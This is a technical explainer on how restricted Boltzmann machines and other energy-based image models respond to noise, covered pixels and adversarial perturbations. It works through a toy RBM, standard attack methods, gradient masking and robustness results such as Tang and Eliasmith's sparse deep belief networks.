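# How restricted Boltzmann machines and other energy-based models respond to manipulated inputs

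## What energy-based models are and how their inputs can be manipulated

An energy-based model assigns every possible input a number, its energy, and treats inputs with lower energy as more likely. The idea comes from statistical physics, where the Boltzmann distribution relates the probability of a system's state to its energy. The classic example is the restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM), a network with one layer of units for the data and one layer of hidden units. *Restricted Boltzmann Machine and Deep Belief Network* (Ghojogh, Ghodsi and colleagues, 2021) traces the RBM back through the Hopfield network, a 1982 model of memory, to the Ising model of magnetism. RBMs were most popular from about 2006, when stacks of them gave deep networks a good starting point for training. Better activation functions and regularisation later made that step unnecessary. *The unbearable lightness of Restricted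 Boltzmann Machines* (Di Sarra, Bravi and Roudi, 2025) acknowledges that deep networks now often outperform RBMs. Biologists still fit RBMs to neural recordings and protein sequences, partly because a small RBM is easy to inspect. Newer energy-based models use a deep network to compute the energy.

A model that learns which inputs are likely could help detect and repair an input that someone has damaged or tampered with. The model should assign the damaged input a high energy, and a small change that lowers the energy should repair it. Whether this works in practice depends on how the model computes energy, how it was trained, and the kind of damage.

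### Energy and probability

Write $E(x)$ for the energy of an input $x$. The model's probability for $x$ is

$$p(x) = \frac{\exp(-E(x))}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{x'} \exp(-E(x')).$$

The partition function $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one (for continuous inputs, the sum becomes an integral). Most of the difficulty comes from $Z$, because nobody can compute it for a model of realistic size. For example, a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has $2^{784}$ possible values, about $10^{236}$, and $Z$ sums over all of them.

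Comparing the probabilities of two inputs does not require $Z$, because $Z$ cancels from their ratio. An input whose energy is lower by 1 is $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely. The slope of the log-probability with respect to the input does not require $Z$ either, because $Z$ does not depend on $x$ and so $\nabla_x \log p(x) = -\nabla_x E(x)$. Anyone who has the model can therefore work out which of two images has the higher probability under it, and which direction to change a pixel to raise or lower an image's probability.

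### The restricted Boltzmann machine

An RBM has visible units $v_i$, one per pixel, and hidden units $h_j$, which come to act as feature detectors. In the standard version every unit is 0 or 1. Connections run only between the two layers, never within one, and this is the restriction in the name. Hinton (2010), in *A Practical Guide to Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, gives the energy of a joint configuration as

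$$E(v,h) = -\sum_i a_i v_i - \sum_j b_j h_j - \sum_{i,j} v_i h_j w_{ij},$$

where $a_i$ and $b_j$ are biases and $w_{ij}$ is the weight between pixel $i$ and hidden unit $j$. A positive weight lowers the energy when both units are on. Because hidden units have no direct links to one another, each depends only on the visible layer, and the same holds the other way round:

$$p(h_j = 1 \mid v) = \sigma\Big(b_j + \sum_i v_i w_{ij}\Big), \qquad p(v_i = 1 \mid h) = \sigma\Big(a_i + \sum_j h_j w_{ij}\Big),$$

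with $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1.

The energy above belongs to an image together with a hidden state. To score the image alone, one sums over all hidden states, and the result is the free energy $F(v)$, defined by $e^{-F(v)} = \sum_h e^{-E(v,h)}$. With 500 hidden units this sum has $2^{500}$ terms, but the missing links within the hidden layer let it factor into one small sum per unit, where $h_j$ is either 0 or 1. Taking logarithms gives

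$$F(v) = -\sum_i a_i v_i - \sum_j \log\Big(1 + e^{\,b_j + \sum_i v_i w_{ij}}\Big).$$

So $p(v) = e^{-F(v)}/Z$, and the free energy of one image costs a single pass through the weights. (In physics, and in the tutorial by Ghojogh and colleagues, "free energy" means a quantity computed from $Z$, one number for the whole system. The RBM literature uses the term for $F(v)$, one number per input.)

Gibbs sampling draws examples from the model. It samples the hidden units from the first conditional probability, then the visible units from the second, and repeats. After enough rounds, the visible layer is a sample from $p(v)$, whatever the starting values. A single round starting from a given image produces a reconstruction of that image. If the image resembles the training data, the reconstruction should roughly match it. A slightly damaged image may be reconstructed with less damage, because the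 hidden units can pass on only the patterns they have learned.

Training should lower the energy of the data and raise the energy of everything else that the model rates as likely. The exact gradient for a weight is the average of $v_i h_j$ on the data minus its average under the model, and the second average needs a very long Gibbs chain. Contrastive divergence replaces that chain with a short one. It starts at a training image, samples the hidden units, makes a reconstruction, and computes the hidden units once more. The weight then changes by

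$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\,\big(\langle v_i h_j\rangle_{\text{data}} - \langle v_i h_j\rangle_{\text{recon}}\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and the angle brackets stand for averages. A variant, persistent contrastive divergence, continues its chains from one update to the next and does not restart them at the data; Hinton recommends it when the aim is a good model of the probabilities.

Hinton notes that the contrastive divergence rule does not follow the gradient of any function, though it works well in many applications. One round of sampling seldom strays far from the training image, so the rule raises energy mainly near the data. A damaged or otherwise odd input far from the data may have low energy simply because no chain reached that region during training. Reconstruction error can also mislead. A chain that barely moves reproduces almost any image nearly unchanged, even if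 the model fits the data badly, and Hinton's advice on the measure is "Use it but don't trust it".

### Deeper models

There are two standard ways to build a deeper model from RBMs. For a deep belief network, one trains an RBM on the data, trains a second RBM on the first one's hidden activations, and repeats this for each further layer. In the finished network, only the top two layers still form an RBM with two-way connections, and the layers below generate downwards from it. A digit model in the lecture *Neural Networks for Machine Learning* has this form, with a ten-way classifier added on top and backpropagation through the whole stack. A deep Boltzmann machine keeps two-way connections between all neighbouring layers, so a hidden layer in the middle receives input from both above and below. This makes even the hidden states for a given image hard to compute. Salakhutdinov and Hinton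 approximate them with a variational method (a simpler distribution fitted to the true one), estimate the model's own averages with persistent chains, and start from layer-by-layer pretraining.

The energy need not come from layers of binary units at all. Song and Kingma (2021), in *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models*, point out that almost any function from inputs to numbers can serve, provided that $Z$ stays finite, so a modern image network with a single output will do. Such a model has no convenient conditional probabilities for Gibbs sampling. Langevin sampling uses the slope of the energy:

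$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\nabla_x E(x_k) + \alpha z_k,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the step size and $z_k$ is fresh Gaussian noise. The first term moves the input downhill in energy, and the noise keeps it from settling at the nearest low point. With infinitely small steps and infinitely many of them, the samples follow $p(x)$ under mild conditions. Actual training runs stop far sooner, and Song and Kingma warn that chains cut short bias the updates, so that the finished model may not capture the data faithfully. The Joint Energy-based Model, which reads an ordinary classifier's outputs as an energy, relies on this kind of sampling, and so do several schemes for purification, the removal of a perturbation before classification.

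### Two ways to classify

An energy-based model can label an image by its energy alone. One trains a single RBM on images and labels together, with an extra group of visible units for the label. To classify a new image, one clamps the pixels, tries each label in turn, and keeps the one with the lowest free energy. Larochelle, Mandel and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Algorithms for the Classification Restricted Boltzmann Machine*, write the resulting probability as

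$$p(y \mid v) = \frac{e^{-F(v,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{-F(v,y')}}.$$

Because $Z$ cancels, the answer is exact and requires no sampling. $Z$ would not cancel if each class had a separate RBM, because each RBM would have its own unknown $Z$. Hinton handles that case by learning the missing constants from labelled data.

The alternative is to pass the hidden activations to a separate classifier. Hinton thinks this is probably the most important use of RBMs. Larochelle and colleagues object that training an RBM without labels does not ensure that it keeps the information the classifier needs, and that using two models means tuning two sets of settings.

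Larochelle and colleagues also note that an ordinary neural network with one hidden layer could compute the formula for $p(y \mid v)$. An attacker can therefore differentiate it with respect to the pixels as with any other network, even though contrastive divergence, not backpropagation, set the weights. Training affects the gradient's direction and perhaps its size, but not whether it exists. Interpreting the network in terms of energy also does not guarantee that it models images well. If training rewards only correct labels, the pixel biases $a_i$ drop out of the objective, and nothing pushes real images towards low energy.

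### Four kinds of manipulation

Random noise changes pixels without regard to the model. Gaussian noise adds a small random amount to each pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise turns a few randomly chosen pixels fully black or white.

Covered pixels are different because the damage is confined to one area and erases what was there. An RBM has no built-in way to mark a pixel as unknown. A binary pixel overwritten with 0 adds nothing to any hidden unit's input, as if the pixel did not exist. The correct treatment of an unknown pixel is to sum over its possible values, which Hinton notes gives a different hidden distribution from leaving the unit out. A pixel overwritten with 1 is worse because it adds its full weight to every hidden unit's input, as if it were real ink.

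An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, usually slightly, so that the model errs. The attacker may accept any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or aim for a particular one (a targeted attack). The attacker knows the model's weights in a white-box attack but can only query the model in a black-box attack. *Defence against adversarial attacks using classical and quantum-enhanced Boltzmann machines* (Kehoe, Wittek and colleagues, 2020) explains that a black-box attacker can still train a substitute model on the answers to the queries and attack that, and the resulting images often cause the original model to err as well.

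Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker alters the training data by adding false examples or swapping labels. Training then lowers the energy of the wrong points. The inputs the model receives later may be unaltered.

Adversarial changes can affect a model far more than random noise of the same size per pixel. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explain why in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A unit's total input is a weighted sum over pixels. If an attacker moves each of $n$ pixels by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. With 784 pixels, weights all of size 0.05, and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the attacker shifts the total input by 3.9, enough to raise a hidden unit's probability of firing from 0.12 to 0.87. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, so they typically change the total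 input by only 0.14, which moves that probability by a percentage point or two.

### Budgets and attacks

An attack needs a limit, or the attacker could replace the whole image. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ sets this limit by capping a norm of the change $\delta = x' - x$. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel, so an L-infinity budget lets the attacker alter every pixel a little. The L2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes, so an L2 budget allows small changes to many pixels or larger changes to a few. On a 784-pixel image with intensities from 0 to 1, a shift of 0.1 everywhere has an L2 norm of 2.8, and the same L2 budget also allows turning seven pixels from black to white. Budgets in different norms are therefore not interchangeable. Carlini and Wagner (2016) write in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that no such norm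 measures human perception perfectly.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big),$$

where $L$ is the classifier's loss on the true label $y$. Every pixel moves by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss, which is the best possible use of an L-infinity budget if the loss is close to linear. The attacker then clips the result to valid pixel values, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes.

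Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind, usually from a random starting point, and projects the image back inside the budget after each one. It takes more computation than FGSM and finds adversarial examples that a single step misses.

DeepFool searches for the smallest L2 change to an image that alters its predicted label. It treats the classifier as linear around the current image, steps to the nearest decision boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes.

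The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for a small change to the input that causes misclassification. It minimises the size of the change plus a weighted term that is lower when the model misclassifies the input. A binary search sets the weight, and a change of variables keeps pixels in their valid range.

AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks: two versions of PGD that tune their own step sizes, one attack that searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and one black-box attack that uses no gradients. An image counts as robustly classified only if the model still classifies it correctly under all four.

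Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues tested a deep classifier that misclassified about 1% of clean images. FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.25$ raised the error to 89.4%, a robust accuracy of 10.6%. Training on random noise evidently gives little protection, since the networks they trained on digits with noise of up to the same size per pixel still had error rates between 86% and 91% under FGSM. Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples made against the current state of the network to the training data, reduced the error to 17.9%. That figure is for a single-step attack, and a stronger attack could well have raised the error again.

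The DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner attacks stop when they succeed, rather than when they reach a set limit on how much they can change an image. If such an attack works as intended on a model, the model's accuracy on the altered images is therefore close to zero. A high accuracy means that someone capped the size of the change, that the images were made to attack a different model, or that the search failed.

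### When an attack fails for the wrong reason

A failed attack is little evidence that a model is robust. Carlini and Wagner stress that attacks can only put an upper limit on robustness, and a weak attack gives a limit too loose to be useful. Their example was defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. It had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but their new attacks succeeded every time.

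This is usually called gradient masking. The adversarial examples still exist, but the gradients that the attacker follows no longer help to find them. Distillation produces outputs so extreme that the loss is almost flat around each image, so the gradient gives the attacker no useful direction. One warning sign is a model that holds up better against white-box attacks than against black-box ones, because a white-box attacker knows more about the model and should do at least as well. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports this pattern in networks adversarially trained with FGSM. One way around the masking was to take a random step before the gradient step.

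Energy-based models are prone to gradient masking for two reasons. Suppose a hidden unit fires with probability 0.6 and the model passes the sampled value, 0 or 1, to a classifier. The sampled value varies from run to run, so gradients computed later in the pipeline vary too, and an attacker who uses the gradient from a single run is relying partly on chance. The sampling step also has no usable derivative, because a tiny change to a pixel nearly always leaves the sampled value unchanged.

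Expectation over transformation deals with the randomness. The attacker runs the model $K$ times on the same image, with fresh random draws $r_1, \dots, r_K$, and follows the average gradient

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_x L\big(f(x; r_k), y\big),$$

where $f(x; r_k)$ is the model's output on the $k$-th run. The chance components tend to cancel, and what remains is the direction that hurts the model on average. This multiplies the cost of every attack step by $K$, which gives a hurried evaluator a reason to choose $K$ too small.

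Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) works around the missing derivative. The attacker runs the real model forwards, including the sampling step, but replaces that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For the hidden unit, the natural replacement is its probability $\sigma$, which has a slope of 0.24 when $\sigma = 0.6$. If a whole cleaning stage returns something close to its input, the attacker can often treat the output as equal to the input and pass the gradient straight through. A crude approximation can weaken the attack, so even a BPDA result is only an upper limit on robustness.

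Both techniques are used in adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence. Attacking a classifier that picks the label with the lowest free energy requires neither, because the computation is exact and smooth, although its gradients can still fade where the probabilities come very close to 0 or 1. Attacking a defence that samples hidden states or runs a Langevin chain before it classifies usually requires both.

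## A small restricted Boltzmann machine worked through: why reconstruction and classification fail

A toy RBM can show how a small change to an input can ruin both its reconstruction and its label. This one is an illustration, not a trained model. It has 100 pixels, each with a grey value of 0.3, and 20 identical hidden units. A pixel's grey value is the probability that it is on. Every weight is 0.2, every hidden bias is -7 and every visible bias is -2. The layers pass each other probabilities rather than sampled zeros and ones, so every run gives the same answer.

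### Reconstructing a clean and an altered image

On the clean image, each hidden unit receives

$$-7 + 100 \times 0.2 \times 0.3 = -1$$

and fires with probability $\sigma(-1) \approx 0.27$. Each pixel then receives $-2 + 20 \times 0.2 \times 0.27 \approx -0.92$, which gives a reconstructed value of about 0.28. The machine returns the clean image almost unchanged.

Suppose an attacker raises every pixel by 0.1, to 0.4. The input to each hidden unit rises by $100 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 = 2$, from -1 to +1, and the unit's probability of firing rises from 0.27 to 0.73. The machine now reconstructs each pixel as about 0.72, so raising the input by 0.1 has raised the output by 0.43.

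If each pixel again moves by 0.1, but up or down at random, most of the changes cancel in the sum. The hidden input typically moves by only 0.2, to between -1.2 and -0.8, and the pixels reconstruct between about 0.25 and 0.32. The reconstruction has no speckle, because every pixel receives the same input from the hidden layer. Even a rare upward shift three times the typical size would only raise the reconstruction to about 0.40. Random noise would do as much damage as the attacker only if all 100 signs came out positive.

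A second pass makes the attacked image worse, raising its pixels from 0.72 to 0.88, where they stay. The clean image drifts the other way and settles near 0.12 after several passes. The tipping point between the two is a grey value of about 0.307. The clean image starts very close to it, which makes this toy model unusually fragile. If the clean pixels were at 0.2, the same attack would move the reconstruction only from 0.14 to 0.28. The damage therefore depends on both the weights and how far each hidden unit is from the steep part of its sigmoid curve.

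### Why aligned changes add up

With $n$ pixels and weights of average size $m$, the attacker's change moves the input to each hidden unit by $\epsilon m n$, the weighted-sum effect described earlier. Changes with random signs average to zero but, if all the weights have the same size, typically move the input by $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$. The attacker's change therefore has $\sqrt{n}$ times the effect of a typical random one, which is 10 times for the toy, 28 for an MNIST digit and about 390 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. In practice weights often shrink as the number of pixels grows, so both effects may grow more slowly than the formulas suggest, but their ratio does not depend on $m$. It does depend on how evenly the weights are spread, so a unit that uses only 25 of its pixels has a ratio of at most 5.

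This is the linear explanation of adversarial examples, which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed against the then common view that extreme nonlinearity was to blame. The sigmoid is not linear, of course, but they point out that people tune sigmoid networks to spend most of their time in the nearly linear middle of the curve, because saturated units are hard to train. Their cleanest test used logistic regression, which amounts to a single sigmoid unit reading the pixels. Trained to tell threes from sevens, it misclassified 1.6% of clean digits and 99% after a sign-aligned change of 0.25 per pixel. The change did not look to a human like anything to do with threes or sevens. (In the toy it looks like a slight brightening only because all the weights are positive.)

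The linear explanation also predicts where adversarial examples lie. If only the direction of the change matters, every large enough step in that direction should produce one. When Goodfellow and colleagues varied $\epsilon$ along the gradient-sign direction for a deep network, they did find wrong labels over long continuous stretches rather than in scattered pockets. The linear explanation also helps explain why an adversarial example made for one model is often misclassified by another, since models trained on the same task tend to learn similar weights.

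Later theory supports parts of this account. Fawzi (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved upper limits on how much adversarial change linear and quadratic classifiers can withstand, and showed that linear classifiers in high dimensions can withstand much more random noise than adversarial change. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that an efficient procedure finds adversarial examples in fully connected networks with random weights, so they do not arise from training. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, found that adversarial examples became easier to construct as image size grew, across several architectures. They leave open whether the cause is the geometry of high-dimensional data or the design of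 the networks.

For deep networks, the linear account may well be incomplete. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, write that there is still no consensus on what causes adversarial examples. They think the main cause may be superposition, where a network represents more features than it has units and the features interfere with each other. Other explanations hold that adversarial examples lie off the thin surface on which real data sit. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) argues that this explanation is incomplete, because earlier work found adversarial examples on that surface too. For a single RBM hidden unit, though, the weighted sum is exact, and any further mechanism would add to its effect.

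### Which changes a reconstruction amplifies

The Jacobian of the reconstruction, the matrix of its derivatives with respect to the input pixels, extends this from one hidden unit to all of them. Let $W$ be the weight matrix, with a row for each pixel and a column for each hidden unit. The hidden probabilities and the reconstruction are

$$p = \sigma(b + W^\top v), \qquad r = \sigma(a + Wp).$$

The slope of $\sigma$ at any point is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$. Let $D_h$ be the diagonal matrix with entries $p_j(1-p_j)$, and $D_v$ the one with entries $r_i(1-r_i)$. A small change $\delta$ in the pixels changes the hidden probabilities by $D_h W^\top \delta$, and these in turn change the reconstruction by $D_v W$ times that amount. The Jacobian is therefore

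$$J = D_v\, W D_h W^\top.$$

The factors apply from right to left. $W^\top\delta$ measures how closely the change matches each hidden unit's weights, and $D_h$ scales each match by how responsive that unit currently is. $W$ then sums the units' weight patterns over the pixels, in proportion to these scaled values, and $D_v$ scales the result at each pixel by how responsive that pixel is.

In the toy model, every entry of $J$ is 0.032, so raising all 100 pixels by a small amount raises each reconstructed pixel by 3.2 times as much. For a change of 0.1 this gives 0.32, less than the actual 0.43, because the multiplier rises to 5 as the hidden input passes through zero. A change whose increases and decreases sum to zero has no effect on the reconstruction. If each pixel changes by 0.1 in a random direction, the changes typically sum to about 1 or −1, which moves each reconstructed pixel by about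 0.032.

An RBM's reconstruction erases any change to the image that leaves the input to every hidden unit the same. Such changes always exist when there are more pixels than hidden units, and they usually make up most of a random perturbation when there are few hidden units. The RBM amplifies changes that resemble the patterns it has learned, unless the relevant hidden units are saturated. Removing random speckle is therefore weak evidence that an RBM can resist an attacker, who would use only changes that it preserves or amplifies.

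No entry of $D_h$ or $D_v$ exceeds 1/4, so one pass can multiply the L2 norm of a change by at most $s^2/16$, where $s$ is the largest singular value of $W$ (the most by which $W^\top$ can stretch a vector). The toy RBM has $s^2 = 80$, so its limit is 5, which it reaches. An RBM with $s < 4$ shrinks every change, whatever its size.

Keeping the weights small enough to shrink every difference has a drawback as a defence. The map then has only one fixed point, so repeated passes would turn every image into the same picture. An RBM that keeps more than one image stable has to amplify differences somewhere. Ideally it would do so only in the gaps between images, far from any real input, but the toy model's clean image lies in such a gap.

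### From a changed reconstruction to a changed label

To classify, give the toy two label units, A and B. Write $U_{jA}$ and $U_{jB}$ for the weights between the labels and hidden unit $j$, $d_A$ and $d_B$ for the label biases, and $x_j$ for the hidden unit's input from the pixels and its own bias. The machine chooses the label with the lower free energy, so define the margin for A as

$$M(v) = F(v,B) - F(v,A) = d_A - d_B + \sum_j \log\frac{1 + e^{x_j + U_{jA}}}{1 + e^{x_j + U_{jB}}}.$$

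A positive margin means that the machine answers A, and the probability of A is $\sigma(M)$. The visible biases have cancelled.

The label weights are +0.5 for A and -0.5 for B, and the label biases are -5 and +5. On the clean image, with $x_j = -1$, each hidden unit contributes 0.27 to the margin. The twenty units together contribute about 5.5 and the biases contribute -10, so the margin is about -4.5. The machine classifies the image as B and gives A a probability of 1%. After the aligned change, each hidden unit contributes 0.73, the margin is about +4.5, and A has a probability of 99%. Random changes typically leave the margin between -5.3 and -3.7, so the probability of A stays below 2.5%.

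Kehoe and colleagues expected free energy to make a classifier robust because it takes all local optima into account, while backpropagation settles into one. The toy machine gives a reason to doubt that argument, regardless of how trained Boltzmann machines respond to attacks. Its free energy sums over all $2^{20}$ hidden states, about a million, but its answer still flips because the pixel changes add up inside each $x_j$.

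How far can an attacker move the margin? The derivative with respect to pixel $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial v_i} = \sum_j W_{ij}\,\big[\sigma(x_j + U_{jA}) - \sigma(x_j + U_{jB})\big].$$

The bracket compares the sigmoid at two points a fixed distance $|U_{jA} - U_{jB}|$ apart. That difference is greatest when the points lie symmetrically around zero, where the curve is steepest, and there it equals $\tanh(|U_{jA} - U_{jB}|/4)$. This caps the derivative everywhere, so it also caps the total change along a straight line from the clean image to the attacked one. For any change of at most $\epsilon$ per pixel,

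$$|\Delta M| \le \epsilon \sum_{i,j} |W_{ij}| \tanh\!\left(\frac{|U_{jA} - U_{jB}|}{4}\right).$$

For the toy this gives $0.1 \times 100 \times 20 \times 0.2 \times \tanh(0.25) \approx 9.8$, against an actual change of 9.1.

The bound guarantees that no attacker limited to 0.046 per pixel can overcome the clean margin of 4.5, which a failed attack could not show. It is nearly tight here, since the label does flip at 0.05. On a trained RBM it would probably be much looser. The bound adds up the weights as if they all pushed the margin the same way, but a pixel that pushes one hidden unit towards A may push another towards B, and the attacker can move that pixel in only one direction. With 784 pixels, 500 hidden units, weights of average size 0.05 and the toy model's label weights, the bound at $\epsilon = 0.1$ is 480, so it would certify only inputs with margins above 480.

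### Finding the dangerous direction in a stack

For a single RBM, the gradient of $M$ shows directly which pixels to change, but a deep stack that samples its hidden layers has no such simple formula. *Vulnerability of Deep Learning* (Kenway, 2018) proposes using the renormalisation group to find the dangerous direction of input change in such a stack. Physicists use this method to follow how the description of a system changes from one scale to the next.

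In Kenway's scheme, each layer of a stack of RBMs turns a probability distribution over one set of hidden units into a distribution over the next. An energy function with a list of coefficients describes each distribution, so an input image becomes a list of coefficients that changes from layer to layer. Kenway assumes that in a well-trained deep stack the coefficients converge to a fixed point, with a different one for each distinct output. Close to a fixed point, each layer multiplies a deviation in a given direction by a factor $\Lambda$. The deviation dies out if $\Lambda$ is below 1, but if $\Lambda$ is above 1 it grows exponentially with depth (a factor of 1.5 per layer makes it about 58 times larger after ten layers), and a tiny change to the image may lead the coefficients to the wrong fixed point.

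To estimate these factors, one samples the hidden layers for a given input, averages chosen products of hidden units, and solves a set of linear equations. A second calculation then traces the sensitivity back to the pixels. It uses the Fisher information matrix $F$, which measures how fast the output distribution $q(y \mid x)$ changes as the input moves:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(y \mid x)\,\|\,q(y \mid x+\delta)\big) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F\,\delta.$$

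The left-hand side is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how distinguishable two distributions are. The eigenvector of $F$ with the largest eigenvalue is the direction in which a small change alters the distribution most.

The toy machine lets us check this last step. With two labels, $F$ equals $p(1-p)$ times the outer product of the margin's gradient with itself, where $p$ is the probability of A. The eigenvector for its only non-zero eigenvalue raises all pixels equally, as the attack does. But for the change of 0.1 per pixel, the formula predicts a divergence of 0.32, while the true value is about 4.5. The machine is so confident on the clean image that $p(1-p)$ is only 0.01, so the output barely responds to the first small step. A low top eigenvalue on a confident prediction is therefore not good evidence of safety.

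Kenway's analysis covers test inputs altered by noise or by an attacker, but not manipulated training data. It is only a proposal, since Kenway did not apply it to a trained network. Its assumption that the layers converge may also fail for a stack of three or four RBMs. Kenway attributes the vulnerability to depth, which seems too strong. Depth can multiply a perturbation, but the toy model has one hidden layer, and the logistic regression that failed on 99% of attacked digits had none.

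### Storing patterns and learning them from noisy copies

*Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026) notes that most other theory about RBMs comes from statistical mechanics. Much of this theory concerns synthetic data, such as data that one RBM generates to train another. Researchers in this field also study whether an RBM's energy has minima at the patterns its weights encode, which bears directly on reconstruction.

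Genovese (2024), in *Pattern reconstruction with restricted Boltzmann machines*, proved that the answer depends on the hidden units' prior, the distribution they would follow if they had no connections. In Genovese's model the visible units are +1 or -1, the patterns are random coin tosses, and the weights of each hidden unit simply are one pattern. There is no training. The prior probability that a hidden unit exceeds a large value $t$ falls off like $e^{-t^q}$. Once one sums out the hidden units, in the limit of low temperature, the energy of an image is proportional to

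$$-\sum_\mu |O_\mu|^p, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1,$$

where the overlap $O_\mu$ is the number of units on which the image agrees with pattern $\mu$ minus the number on which it disagrees.

Some rough arithmetic shows why $p$ matters. In a machine with 10,000 visible units and 1,000 patterns, an image identical to one pattern has an overlap of 10,000 with it and an accidental overlap of typically about 100 with each of the others. Flipping one unit lowers the large overlap by 2 and raises or lowers each of the other 999 by 2. With binary hidden units, which correspond to $p = 1$, the pattern's own term resists the flip with a force of 2, while the others together push with a force of about 60 in a more or less random direction. Many single flips therefore lower the energy, and the image drifts away from the pattern. With $p = 3$, which corresponds to a heavier-tailed prior with $q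 = 1.5$, the pattern's own term resists the flip about 180 times as strongly as all the others together push.

Genovese's theorems make this precise for large machines. For $q$ between 1 and 2, a wide region around the pattern contains minima deeper than the pattern, but all of them lie within a few flips of it, and that number of flips grows only as a power of the logarithm of the machine's size. For Gaussian hidden units ($q = 2$, the case equivalent to the Hopfield network), a small fraction of units comes out wrong, provided there are few enough hidden units per visible unit. For $q$ above 2, there are no minima near any pattern once the ratio of hidden to visible units passes some constant. Genovese calls this a "strong indication" that binary hidden units fail too. Ordinary RBMs may still be able to reconstruct digits, because training can spread a pattern over many hidden units, as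 the toy does with its 20 identical ones.

These results cover neither corrupted test inputs nor noisy training data. When $q$ is below 2, a search that starts at the pattern and flips single units as long as the energy falls ends close to the pattern. A search that starts at a damaged copy could stop in a shallower minimum, which the theorem does not rule out. Genovese does not estimate how much damage the machine can undo.

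Noisy training data is the subject of a theorem by Agliari, Lepre and Roscani (2026), in *Classifications in modular restricted Boltzmann machines*. They join several RBMs, called modules, through their Gaussian hidden units, with negative links that discourage two modules from settling on the same pattern. The training set never contains the true patterns, only labelled copies in which each entry has independently flipped with probability $(1-r)/2$. The obvious estimate of a pattern is the average of its $M$ copies divided by $r$, and its mean squared error is

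$$\rho = \frac{1 - r^2}{M r^2}.$$

By the theorem, these averages are very nearly a resting point of contrastive divergence with one sampling step, meaning that the expected update is close to zero if the weights start there. The bound on this update has four terms, for the randomness of sampling, the noise in the training copies, the noise in each small training batch, and the accidental overlap between patterns. The first three shrink exponentially as sampling becomes less random, $\rho$ falls and batches grow. The last shrinks only as one over the square root of the number of visible units, up to a logarithmic factor.

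The theorem does not show that training finds these weights, so Agliari and colleagues also ran the training, starting from zero and from random weights. They used three modules of 5,000 visible units, 20 patterns and 50 noisy copies of each pattern. They set $\rho$ to 0.01 and 0.2, meaning that about 9% and 35% of entries were flipped. In every run the weights converged to the averages, but more slowly when the copies were noisier.

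Only the simulations used corrupted test inputs. With the averages as weights, the machine received new noisy copies, and its hidden units identified the right pattern across the range of settings where earlier theory predicted success. In a harder test, every module received the same blend of three noisy patterns, and each had to pick out a different one. This worked only within a limited range of settings. When the links between modules were too weak, the modules stayed on the blend. When the links were too strong or the training copies too noisy, the machine failed to recover any of the patterns.

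All of this noise was random, and the patterns were synthetic. With 35% of its 5,000 entries flipped at random, an image still has an overlap of about 1,500 with its own pattern, compared with about 70 for an unrelated one. An attacker needs fewer flips. Two random patterns differ in about half their entries, and flipping half of those (a quarter of the total) makes the image equally close to both. The training result also covers only random noise. Independent flips average out over many copies, but an attacker who flipped the same entries in every copy would shift the average itself, however many copies were collected.

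## Noise and covered pixels: the Robust Boltzmann Machine and sparse deep belief networks

Image damage can make an energy-based model fail even without an attacker. Random changes mostly cancel in a hidden unit's weighted sum if they brighten pixels as often as they darken them, but everyday damage often changes the brightness of many pixels in the same direction. A white border brightens every pixel it covers, and a scarf replaces half a face with one texture. Tang and Eliasmith (2010), in *Deep networks for robust visual recognition*, trained a deep belief network on clean MNIST digits and tested it on damaged ones. Its error rose from about 1% to 66% with a white border that did not touch the digit, 34% with a rectangular block of random size and position, and 80% with randomly chosen pixels turned white. Random guessing would give an error of about 90%.

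### Sparse first-layer connections

The border result is the most surprising of these because every stroke of the digit is still visible. Tang and Eliasmith attribute it to the first layer's long-range weights. Each hidden unit connects to all 784 pixels, and although its large weights cluster in one area, the small ones elsewhere still affect its input. Edge pixels are black in nearly every training digit, so training does little to set their weights. When those pixels turn white, their weights all add to every hidden unit's input.

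Their remedy is to connect each hidden unit only to a randomly placed patch of 7 by 7 pixels. Training stays the same except that the weights outside the patch remain at zero, which leaves a sixteenth of the original first-layer weights. The higher layers keep their full connections. Tang and Eliasmith then added a denoising procedure, described below, and for comparison trained both kinds of network on digits that already contained the noise. The error rates were:

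| Network | Clean | Border | Block | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.03% | 66.14% | 33.78% | 79.83% |
| Sparse | 1.19% | 2.46% | 21.84% | 65.50% |
| Sparse with denoising | 1.24% | 1.29% | 19.09% | 3.83% |
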